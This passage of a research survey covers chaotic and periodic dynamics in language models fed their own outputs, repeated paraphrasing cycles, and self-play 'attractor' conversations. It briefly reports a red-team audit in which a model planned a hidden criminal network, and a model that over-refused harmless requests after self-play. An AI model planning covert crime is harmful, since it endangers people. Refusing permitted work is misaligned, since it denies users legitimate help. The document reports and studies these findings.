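L measures how differently the model continues after each token, and equals 2/T in the two-token example. In Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B, L was mostly above the threshold of 2, so mixtures just above and just below one half moved towards opposite tokens.

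Backour ran these models only on the pure tokens and mixed the resulting logits by formula, which isolates the effect of the softmax. The networks themselves also distort mixtures. A model asked for the colour of mixtures such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky" gave "red" an average probability of 99.5%.

### Periodic and chaotic loops

Iterating the map tanh(x/T) always converges to a fixed point. More generally, if the input and output embeddings are the same and there is no transformer between them, F is the modern Hopfield update, which lowers an energy at every step. So when the embeddings are the same, cycles and chaos can occur only with a transformer between them.

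In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied the map with the transformer included, in 15 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the most detailed experiments, Qwen2.5-0.5B received a fixed 37-token prompt followed by a single 896-dimensional vector x. At each step, the average embedding replaced x. Because the prompt was fixed, x is the complete state and the same map acts at every step, as in a recurrent network without input. Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a steering vector added to the residual stream.

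If the input and output embeddings are the same, the derivative of the map has three factors:

DF(x) = (1/T) · Σ · J.

Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the predicted probabilities, and J is the Jacobian of the network from x to its final hidden vector. If the input and output embeddings differ, the covariance between them replaces Σ. In the two-token example, J is 1. When the tokens are equally likely, their embeddings, +1 and −1, have variance 1, so the slope is 1/T. At the attractor near 0.96, the variance is 0.083, and dividing it by T = 0.5 gives the slope of 0.17 found earlier.

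The formula helps explain why chaos appears at intermediate temperatures. At a high enough temperature, the factor 1/T makes the map contractive, so every state converges to the same fixed point. At a low temperature, one token usually has almost all the probability, and the covariance shrinks faster than 1/T grows. In four long temperature sweeps without steering, Jones found chaos only between T ≈ 0.63 and 1.9, with periodic behavior in some ranges between those values.

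Steering makes small changes grow faster, mainly by making several tokens compete, which raises the covariance. Jones separated the effects of the covariance and the network by recording the states of steered loops and, at those states, combining one factor from the steered model with the other from the unsteered model. Using the steered covariance with the unsteered network raised the growth rate by 0.81 per step, while using the unsteered covariance with the steered network lowered it by 0.49.

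Jones called a loop chaotic if its largest Lyapunov exponent was above 0.001 and its state did not repeat with any period up to 32 steps. In one map of the small model, covering 65,536 combinations of temperature and steering strength, 54% of loops met this criterion over 300 steps. Of 192 such loops chosen at random, 16 were slow to settle. The other 176 were still not periodic after 100,000 steps, but this does not prove that they are chaotic.

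Chaos also appeared in larger models. Temperature produced it without steering in 11 of 14 models, and with steering it covered 21% of one map of Llama-3.3-70B. In Qwen2.5-72B it occupied only a narrow band, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, contracted instead. The meaning of the steering vector mattered little, as random directions produced slightly more chaos than a vector built from philosophical sentences.

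These chaotic attractors seem to be low-dimensional. At three settings, Jones found one expanding direction, while the next three contracted strongly. A standard estimate of the dimension in such cases is

1 + λ₁/|λ₂|,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest exponents. The result was between 1.1 and 1.4 in a space of 896 dimensions, whereas in large random networks the dimension grows with the number of units.

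### Predicted and proved behaviour

In periodic ranges, the most probable tokens form repeating text, such as "is it is it". The vector fed back is still a mixture. In one three-step loop that produces "The existence" after a blank line, the most probable tokens had probabilities of only 74%, 36% and 21%. At the same temperature and steering strength, the model could settle into either of these loops, depending on the starting vector. When Jones raised the steering strength from 6.42% to 6.52% of a typical residual vector's length, the three-step loop became chaotic, while the "is it" loop remained.

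The route to chaos followed a classical pattern in which the period doubled from 3 to 6, 12, 24 and so on as the steering strength increased. The intervals between doublings shrank, and the ratio of successive intervals reached 4.6688. Theory predicts that this ratio approaches Feigenbaum's constant, 4.6692, for a broad class of maps.

Jones also proved that three periodic orbits exist, using interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with a range certain to contain the exact value. One has period 8. The other two, with periods 2 and 3, exist at the same setting. All three attract nearby states, so they are proven attractors of a full transformer with its trained weights, under this kind of feedback. The proofs guarantee this attraction only in extremely small neighbourhoods, and they do not show which attractor the usual starting state reaches.

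A further test measured how long states take to pass a ghost, which forms here when a stable and an unstable "is it" loop merge at a critical steering strength. If we look only at every second step, each loop is a pair of fixed points. Just past the critical strength, the position v along the slow direction follows approximately

v → v + |a|ε + |b|v²,

where ε is the distance from the critical strength. Jones computed |a| ≈ 4.83 and |b| ≈ 25.4 from the network's derivatives, without fitting them to trajectories. For ε = 0.00001, the formula predicts 71 iterations to pass a fixed stretch around the ghost, and the model took 71. For ε = 0.0001, both numbers were 14.

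Jones then made forecasts for four new cases before running their trajectories. In 42 of 48 passages, the measured time was within one iteration of the forecast. The six misses all came from one period-6 loop, where passages were 3% to 5% faster than predicted. Seven of the forecasts were for five iterations or fewer, where a margin of one is generous, but others were accurate for passages of more than 100 iterations. The count of 42 uses a smooth approximation that Jones made the main forecast only after the first 24 passages. All 24 had agreed with the approximation, and 23 had agreed with the original main forecast.

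This system's text can repeat even when its dynamics are chaotic. In one case, the most probable token followed the same seven-token cycle for 2,000 steps, while the probabilities never repeated and the Lyapunov exponent was +0.09.

### When rounding errors change the text

A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order when it processes a request in a different batch. Because it rounds after each addition, the order can change the last digits of the sum. Contraction removes this error in a periodic loop, but the error grows in a chaotic one. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.3 per step, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches 1% after about 107 steps.

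Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops of the small model twice using 64-bit numbers, changing only the batch layout. By the end, the most probable tokens differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops but in only 7 of the periodic ones. With an identical layout, all runs matched exactly. The contrast between chaotic and periodic loops disappeared with 16-bit numbers in the common bfloat16 format, because the two runs usually diverged within one or two steps for both kinds of loop.

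This map repeatedly replaces one average vector after a fixed prompt, whereas ordinary text generation appends definite tokens to a growing context. Jones does not claim that ordinary sampled text is chaotic in the same sense.

Jones also tested how often the batch layout changes answers. When Qwen2.5-7B solved 256 grade-school math problems with Soft Thinking, changing the batch size from 16 to 8 altered 21% of the answers, compared with 2.3% for greedy decoding. The batch change still altered 17.6% when the Soft Thinking procedure fed back only the most probable token, so the averaging accounts for little of the difference from greedy decoding.

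In three reasoning models, the layout changed 15% to 29% of answers with Soft Thinking and 10% to 22% with ordinary sampled reasoning. Unfinished reasoning was much more sensitive than completed reasoning. Of the 293 changes, 290 were on problems where at least one run reached a length limit. When both runs finished within the limits, the layout changed 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers and none of 477 sampled ones.

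Chaos in the map did not predict ordinary accuracy either. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on multiplication problems whose prompts produced chaotic loops. After adjustment for problem difficulty, its accuracy on these problems was 0.15 points higher, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 1.7.

### Perturbed chains of thought

*Chaos in reason* looks for chaos in ordinary greedy generation, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The researchers added random vectors with lengths between 0.00025 and 0.0005 to the embeddings of the prompt, then measured how the resulting runs separated. They compared final-layer vectors over windows of 16 tokens and fitted an exponential curve to the distance between runs:

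d(t) ≈ d₀e^(λt).

The fits were generally poor. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden vectors could shrink. Then one token differed and the distance jumped. The researchers therefore also counted how many tokens came before the first difference.

A small change can abruptly alter the generated text without exponential growth, because tokens are discrete. Suppose a program prints A if a number is above 0.5 and B otherwise, then continues from that letter. The inputs 0.4999 and 0.5001 lead to different texts, although nothing gradually amplified the difference between them. Similarly, when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can switch which one is chosen. After the first different token, the two runs have different contexts, so the difference between them is no longer a small disturbance.

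The perturbation also acts at every step, because the altered prompt stays in the context and the model keeps attending to it. A constant change in input leaves a lasting difference even in a contractive system. One experiment shows that this repeated influence matters. When the researchers limited the model's attention to a medium-sized window of recent tokens, the altered prompt left the window before any token changed, and the runs never diverged.

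Rounding may also contribute. The model used 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.0005 apart for values between 0.5 and 1. Within the forward pass, smaller perturbations had proportionally smaller effects, down to a floor set by rounding. Rounding therefore did not erase the perturbations used, but it could still decide near ties between tokens. A stronger test would use higher precision and several perturbation sizes. In a chaotic system, a tenfold smaller perturbation should delay the separation by ln(10)/λ steps, or 23 steps for λ = 0.1.

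The researchers also found that attention and the small networks between attention steps can amplify disturbances, since the largest stretching factor of each was above 1 in every layer. But stretching in each step need not produce stretching overall. In Jones's attracting period-8 loop, every step stretched some direction by a factor of 1.2 to 21, yet all disturbances shrank over the whole loop.

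As further evidence, *Chaos in reason* reports estimates of the correlation dimension. This method counts the fraction C(ε) of pairs of states closer than ε and looks for the relation

C(ε) ∝ ε^D.

D is 1 for a curve and 2 for a surface, as in the neighbour counts used to measure intrinsic dimension. Final-layer states followed such a relation with a low D, while first-layer states resembled random vectors. The researchers treat D as a sign of structure rather than a precise dimension, because its value depended on the distance measure.

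A random walk can also give a low value. Because squared distances in a high-dimensional walk grow linearly with the number of steps, the fraction of pairs closer than ε is proportional to ε², which gives D = 2 without any attractor. Independent random vectors are too weak a control, since successive hidden states share a topic and most of their context. When the model sampled at T = 0.6, the relation no longer held in the last layer. The researchers interpret this as noise suppressing chaos, but sampling may also have removed repetitions that brought many states close together. The study shows that small changes can redirect a chain of thought, but not that they grow exponentially.

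### Noisy models of reasoning

Other researchers treat the unpredictable part of reasoning as noise. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the final-layer vector after each sentence in about 9,800 reasoning texts from eight older models. They modelled the change from one sentence to the next as

h(t+1) = h(t) + V(M_k Vᵀh(t) + b_k) + noise.

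V contains 40 principal components, which account for about half the variance. The index k labels a hidden regime that switches at random, with probabilities that depend on the current regime. Each regime has its own matrix M_k, offset b_k and noise level. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) also models reasoning as switching between persistent hidden regimes.

Carson and Reisizadeh chose four regimes after clustering the errors of a single linear model. Clustering alone is weak evidence, because several bell curves can fit almost any irregular distribution better than one can. Prediction on new texts is a better test, and in that test the single linear model explained 51% of the variance and the switching model 68%. In a separate comparison, the full model explained 74%, a version with one regime 58%, and a version whose drift ignored the current state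 35%, so both the regimes and the current state helped with prediction.

The fitted dynamics depended on the language model. When fitted to mathematics texts from Llama-2-70B, they explained 73% of the variance on similar texts from that model, but 48% on mathematics texts from Mistral-7B.

A regime in this model need not be an attractor. Even a long-lasting regime brings the 40 coordinates to a fixed point only if every eigenvalue of I + M_k has an absolute value below 1, and the model can predict well without meeting this condition.

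Carson and Reisizadeh also inserted misleading statements into chains of thought and repeatedly asked the language model whether a false claim was true. The probability of "true" usually stayed near zero or rose close to one. A model with three regimes correctly predicted whether it would end near zero or one in 88% of cases for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B. This resembles a switch between two basins, but the misleading statements remained in the context and could themselves keep the answer on one side.

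We cannot tell from the noise term whether reasoning is chaotic, because the term includes everything the fitted model fails to predict. That error could come from random sampling, information left out of the 40 coordinates, or the growth of small differences. To separate these causes, researchers would have to run the language model itself from slightly different states with the same random numbers.

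## Stable patterns in repeated rewriting and in conversations between models

A language model can also take a whole finished text as its next input, as when it repeatedly rewrites a text or exchanges messages with another copy of itself. Researchers have reported attractors in both cases. The evidence is stronger for rewriting, where the current version of the text is the complete state.

### Paraphrases that alternate

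In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to paraphrase each of 1,000 English sentences, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The models were Mistral-7B, two Llama 3 models, three Qwen2.5 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Four of them also paraphrased 400 Chinese sentences.

One might expect the wording to wander further and further from the original. Instead, each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. In one example, GPT-4o mini began a sentence about the filibuster with "In this way", then "In this manner", then "In this way" again. To measure this, Wang and colleagues used the score

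τ = 1 − average of d(T_i, T_{i−2}),

where T_i is the text after round i, and d is the number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so τ shows a cycle only if successive versions differ, as they did here. With a prompt that demanded varied grammar, the average distance was 0.68 between a text and its direct paraphrase, but 0.33 between versions two rounds apart.

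A simple rule would produce such a cycle. Suppose a model can produce four wordings, A, B, C and D, ordered from most to least probable, and always outputs the most probable one that differs from its input. Starting from D, it produces A, B, A, B and so on. If the output must also differ from the version before the input, the model cycles through A, B and C. When Wang and colleagues gave the models the previous version as well, the paraphrases did repeat with period three.

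The models' rewrites also became more predictable. When GPT-4o mini repeatedly paraphrased paragraphs, the perplexity of each new version given the last one fell to about 1.19, or a typical probability of 84% per token. The earlier version became almost as easy to predict from the later one.

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to the reversibility of paraphrasing, since the original is a valid paraphrase of its paraphrase. In their tests on paragraphs, paraphrasing scored 0.80, and other reversible tasks scored 0.83 (clarifying), 0.86 (polishing), 0.65 (changing informal to formal style) and 0.87 (translating back and forth). Translation alternates between two languages by design, so its score shows only that the text in each language stays nearly the same.

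The cycle survived several attempts to break it:

| Change | Effect on the cycle |
|---|---|
| Random choice among four prompts | Continued |
| Alternating between four models | Continued |
| Prompt demanding varied grammar | τ fell from 0.80 to 0.67 |
| Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round | τ fell from 0.77 to 0.73 |
| Random insertions and deletions, also 5% | τ fell to 0.66 |
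| Swapping words, also 5% | τ fell to 0.62 |
| Higher temperature | Continued, with larger differences, until the text became nonsense |

The temperature result is weaker than it looks because, by default, the program drew ten candidates and passed on the most probable one, which removes much of the randomness. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. Choosing the least predictable one also weakened it but changed the meaning more.

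This is still some of the best evidence for an attractor in generated text. The same update acts in every round, many starting texts lead to the same kind of cycle, and the cycle withstands repeated disturbances. However, each text has its own pair of versions, so there are many small attractors rather than one that all texts reach. A cleaner test would disturb the text once and check whether it returns to the same pair. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites work by Tacheny in which the wording of the prompt strongly affected whether repeated rewriting converged or kept exploring.

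### The "spiritual bliss" state

In self-play, a model talks to a copy of itself. The transcript keeps growing, so only a projection of it can settle, such as the topic or style of the latest messages.

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety and behaviour report released with the model in May 2025. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as telling them they had complete freedom. The conversations typically moved from greetings to philosophy, then to effusive gratitude, and finally to spiritual language, emoji and near-empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

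The card gives separate figures for the topic and for the final state:

| What happened | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Two copies began to discuss consciousness or their own existence | 90–100% |
| Two copies reached themes such as cosmic unity by turn 30 | "Most" (no percentage given) |
| The model reached the bliss state within 50 turns of a test with an assigned task or role | About 13% |

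Later accounts sometimes merge the first two rows. Ko and Geiping, for example, write that more than 90% of conversations went through the whole progression. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript and "eternal" in 99.5%, but the most common emoji appeared in only 65.5%. Emoji are at best a rough guide to whether a conversation turned spiritual, since it can do so without them.

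The 13% figure is arguably the most interesting, because those conversations started far from philosophy. In one, an auditor tried to draw out dangerous behaviour and the model had been planning a hidden criminal network, yet the conversation ended with lines of Buddhist-style verse. A state that models reach from such different starting points is more like an attractor than one they reach only when invited to talk about anything.

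When Anthropic let the two copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual stage. The final state may therefore result partly from making the copies continue after they would normally have stopped.

Later Claude models behave differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the most common topic in 200 conversations of 30 turns per model:

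| Model | Most common topic | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

The 35% for Opus 4 need not contradict the earlier 90–100%, because a conversation can touch on consciousness without being mainly about it. According to *Section 7* of the same summary, 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops of comments about the conversation, rather than in bliss or strings of emoji. The pattern therefore differs between models, even those from the same company.

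### A wider range of endings

An informal catalogue from February 2026 extended the experiment to many other models, with 30 turns and five open-ended opening prompts for each. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and procedures, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast drifted into invented technical and mystical language, and copies of Claude Opus 4.5 said goodbye and then exchanged silence.

Two variations tested how easily copies of GPT-5.2 talking to each other could be kept from their usual pattern. In the first, the conversation began with climbing, but the copies were soon drafting optimized lines about gym grades and ended by repeating the same line to each other. In the second, the copies were told not to design any systems or frameworks. They chatted normally at first but had built a decision procedure by turn 22, even though the instructions stayed in the context throughout.

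The catalogue also tracks OLMo, an open model, across its public training checkpoints. At one point in supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example answers, all five conversations fell into word-for-word repetition. Training on preferences between answers made the conversations more varied. Late in reinforcement learning, four of five conversations shrank to short, meditative messages. The finished models' conversations had no single typical ending.

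Readers raised several doubts. All five prompts invited free exploration, which may have encouraged spiritual or philosophical talk. The Opus 4.5 copies seemed to know from the start that they were talking to another AI, so their instructions may have differed from the ones reported. In one conversation, a copy said it had been human all along, but the marker for a user's turn may have confused it. Five conversations per model are also too few to estimate how often a given ending occurs.

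### Do models have their own endpoint regions?

Ko and Geiping used a more controlled setup. Two models debated one of 20 topics, such as free college or the death penalty, for 20 turns. One received reasons to support a statement and the other reasons to oppose it. The study lists ten models but reports separation scores for eight. Its analysis of mixed pairs covers seven models, in 16 of the 21 possible pairs. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the eight, debated only itself, for 10 turns instead of 20.

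A separate program turned each message into a sentence embedding, a vector of 384 numbers that represents its content. Ko and Geiping subtracted each topic's average vector and compared the final messages. The self-play conversations started in a shared region and moved towards regions that differed between models.

To measure how distinct these regions are, they divided the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and those of its nearest rival by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score can't fall below 1. If W_A and W_B are the average squared distances of the endpoints from their own centres, and D is the distance between the centres, the score equals

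S = 1 + (W_B + D²)/W_A.

Two models with identical endpoints would score 2. The eight measured scores range from 1.50 to 4.08, and four are below 2. Grok 4.1 scored 1.55, which under the formula implies that its centre is 0.32 from Gemini Flash's, whereas its own endpoints are typically 0.56 from their centre.

The regions may still be distinguishable, because a small but consistent shift can separate two groups in 384 dimensions. Another measure, the silhouette score, compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the plane of the first two principal components, the score was 0.066 when Ko and Geiping grouped the endpoints by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by topic. The endpoints therefore cluster more by model than by topic, but the groups overlap considerably.

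Three checks support the view that the difference between models is real. The regions remained when both copies had a neutral role instead of arguing opposing sides. Selected debates ended in similar places when repeated with three random seeds, and a different embedding program gave broadly the same results.

However, the spread across topics shrank between the first and last turn for three models and grew for five, so the endpoints did not generally converge. This comparison is imperfect because six models have exactly the same spread at the first turn, which suggests that the first-turn spread reflects the shared opening text rather than the models' own replies.

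### When different models meet

In mixed pairs, the final messages of the two models were on average 23.6% closer together than in self-play. The figure was 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and slightly negative for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. To find out which model had moved, Ko and Geiping calculated

α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖².

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' self-play endpoints on a topic, and m is where model A ends when it debates B. α is 0 if A ends at its own self-play endpoint and 1 if it moves all the way to B's. The average α was lowest for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.27, and highest for GPT-4.1 nano, at 0.67. But GPT-4.1 nano debated only one other model, so its average is weak evidence of how it responds to partners in general.

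Chance can also produce a positive α. Suppose A's endpoint is −1 or +1 at random, whoever its partner is, and B's is always 0. If A ends at the same value in both runs, α is 0, and if it ends at different values, α is 2. The average is 1, even though B has no influence. Replacing the mixed debate with a second self-play run would show how much of the measured pull comes from this random variation.

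The models' behaviour gives independent evidence that they influence each other. A judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored each message for traits such as flattery and comments about the conversation itself. In self-play, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation far more than any other model, and its partners did so more when talking to it than in their own self-play. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering.

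The influence was often unequal. Claude Haiku pulled Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash much more than they pulled it, but its small advantage over Qwen 3.5 could be due to chance. Mixed debates typically ended off the line between the two self-play endpoints, at a distance of about 80% of the line's length, although ordinary variation between topics accounts for most of this distance.

### Longer dialogues and safety

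*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested seven models in longer self-play conversations, with five conversations of 60 messages per model and an open-ended prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the transcripts in overlapping stretches of 14 messages and assigned each stretch to one of six phases. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the last two phases, which correspond to spiritual bliss, within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases.

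A conversation that stays in one phase for 30 messages is better evidence of stability than a single final message. But the judge had to choose from a fixed list of phases, and it was one of the models it judged.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues then gave the models a set of harmful requests, with the finished conversations placed before them in the context. The share of safe responses rose in all five models that had room to improve, though only marginally for GPT-4.1 nano. It rose more after conversations that ended in bliss, but those conversations and the others came mostly from different models. An arithmetic dialogue also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer, so spiritual content may not be necessary for the effect. Most models did not become much more likely to refuse harmless requests, but Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many as before.

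### Three explanations

One explanation is that feedback amplifies small biases. *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Alexander, 2025) compares the conversations to having an AI copy a picture, then copy the copy, and so on, which can turn the picture into a caricature. Similarly, each copy of the model might make its reply slightly warmer or more philosophical than the message it received.

Let x be the strength of such a tendency, and suppose each reply changes it as

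x → tanh(1.1x).

A tendency that starts at 0.01 reaches 0.1 after about 25 replies and eventually levels off near 0.5. If the factor is 0.9 instead of 1.1, the tendency fades. A small change in training could therefore make one pattern disappear and another take over, as seems to have happened between Claude models. The debates also fit this explanation. The average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the late ones, even though many of the debaters had opposing roles. Researchers could test the idea directly by giving a model messages with different amounts of a trait and measuring whether its reply contains more or less of that trait than the message did.

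Amplification does not explain why particular traits grow. A second explanation is that long conversations move a model away from the assistant persona, the helpful character its developers trained it to adopt. Ko and Geiping describe the "Assistant Axis" study by Lu and colleagues (2026), which identified a direction in a model's activations along which this drift occurs. The drift is particularly strong when conversations are about the model itself or involve a vulnerable user. Self-play often turns to the models' own nature, so it may encourage the same drift.

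If this account is right, the activations should move along the axis before the style changes, and holding them in place should prevent the usual ending. The account is less informative about where a model goes after leaving the persona. It also fits poorly with the GPT-5.2 conversations, in which both copies kept offering plans and asking for the information they needed to tailor them, which looks more like exaggerating the assistant persona than leaving it.

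Another proposal is that unusual conversations undo the effect of fine-tuning, so the model falls back on the behaviour of its base model, which was trained only to predict text. This could explain word-for-word repetition, which resembles the token-level loops of small models. But OLMo's meditative endings became more common late in reinforcement learning, and different Claude models have different typical topics, which suggests that the later stages of training help create the endings. The explanations can also be combined, since drift away from the persona could expose a tendency that feedback then amplifies.

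### What would show an attractor

The last message in an experiment may not show where the conversation would have settled. Ko and Geiping found that conversations were still moving away from their opening topics as the debates went on, so 20 turns may be too few. Whether the debates seem to settle also depends on the measure used. Their vocabulary narrowed and their wording became more repetitive, but the similarity in meaning between messages stayed flat or fell.

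If one model always writes formally and another always writes enthusiastically, the sentence embeddings of their messages will occupy different regions even if the conversation has no attractor. A comparison with single replies to unrelated prompts would show how much of the separation is ordinary style. Embeddings of the last message also leave out the rest of the transcript, and a style can persist because earlier examples of it remain in the model's context. As with the activations of trained networks, a plot of principal components can't establish whether there is an attractor.

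For a stronger test, researchers could wait until a conversation seems to have settled, insert a message about tax law or cooking, continue for another hundred turns, and compare the result with an uninterrupted copy. If the effects of weak interruptions fade and strong ones lead to a different lasting pattern, the conversation has something like basins of attraction. Repeating the test with the old transcript removed would show whether the pattern depends on the accumulated text or re-forms from the latest message alone. Because the models sample their replies, researchers should also report how long each pattern lasts and how often the conversation leaves it.

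### Why an endpoint need not reveal a preference

A series of small choices can lead a self-play conversation to an ending without the model aiming for it at any step, so the ending may not reflect a preference, even though no person steers the conversation. In the map x → tanh(1.1x), each reply goes only slightly beyond the last one, and the rule does not compare the final state with the alternatives. Similarly, the paraphrasing models keep returning to the same two wordings but show no sign of valuing the alternation.

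When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 transcripts of its bliss conversations, the model described them as positive and concluded that such conversations should continue. That answer may come from the same tendency towards enthusiasm that shaped the conversations. However, when copies of the model could end their conversations, they usually did so before reaching the bliss state.

Anthropic has tested Opus 4's preferences by offering it pairs of tasks and recording which one it carried out. The same method could offer the model a choice between continuing a bliss conversation, starting a different one and stopping, with the options worded in several ways. If the model consistently chose to continue, that would be evidence of a preference that the conversation's endpoint alone cannot provide.
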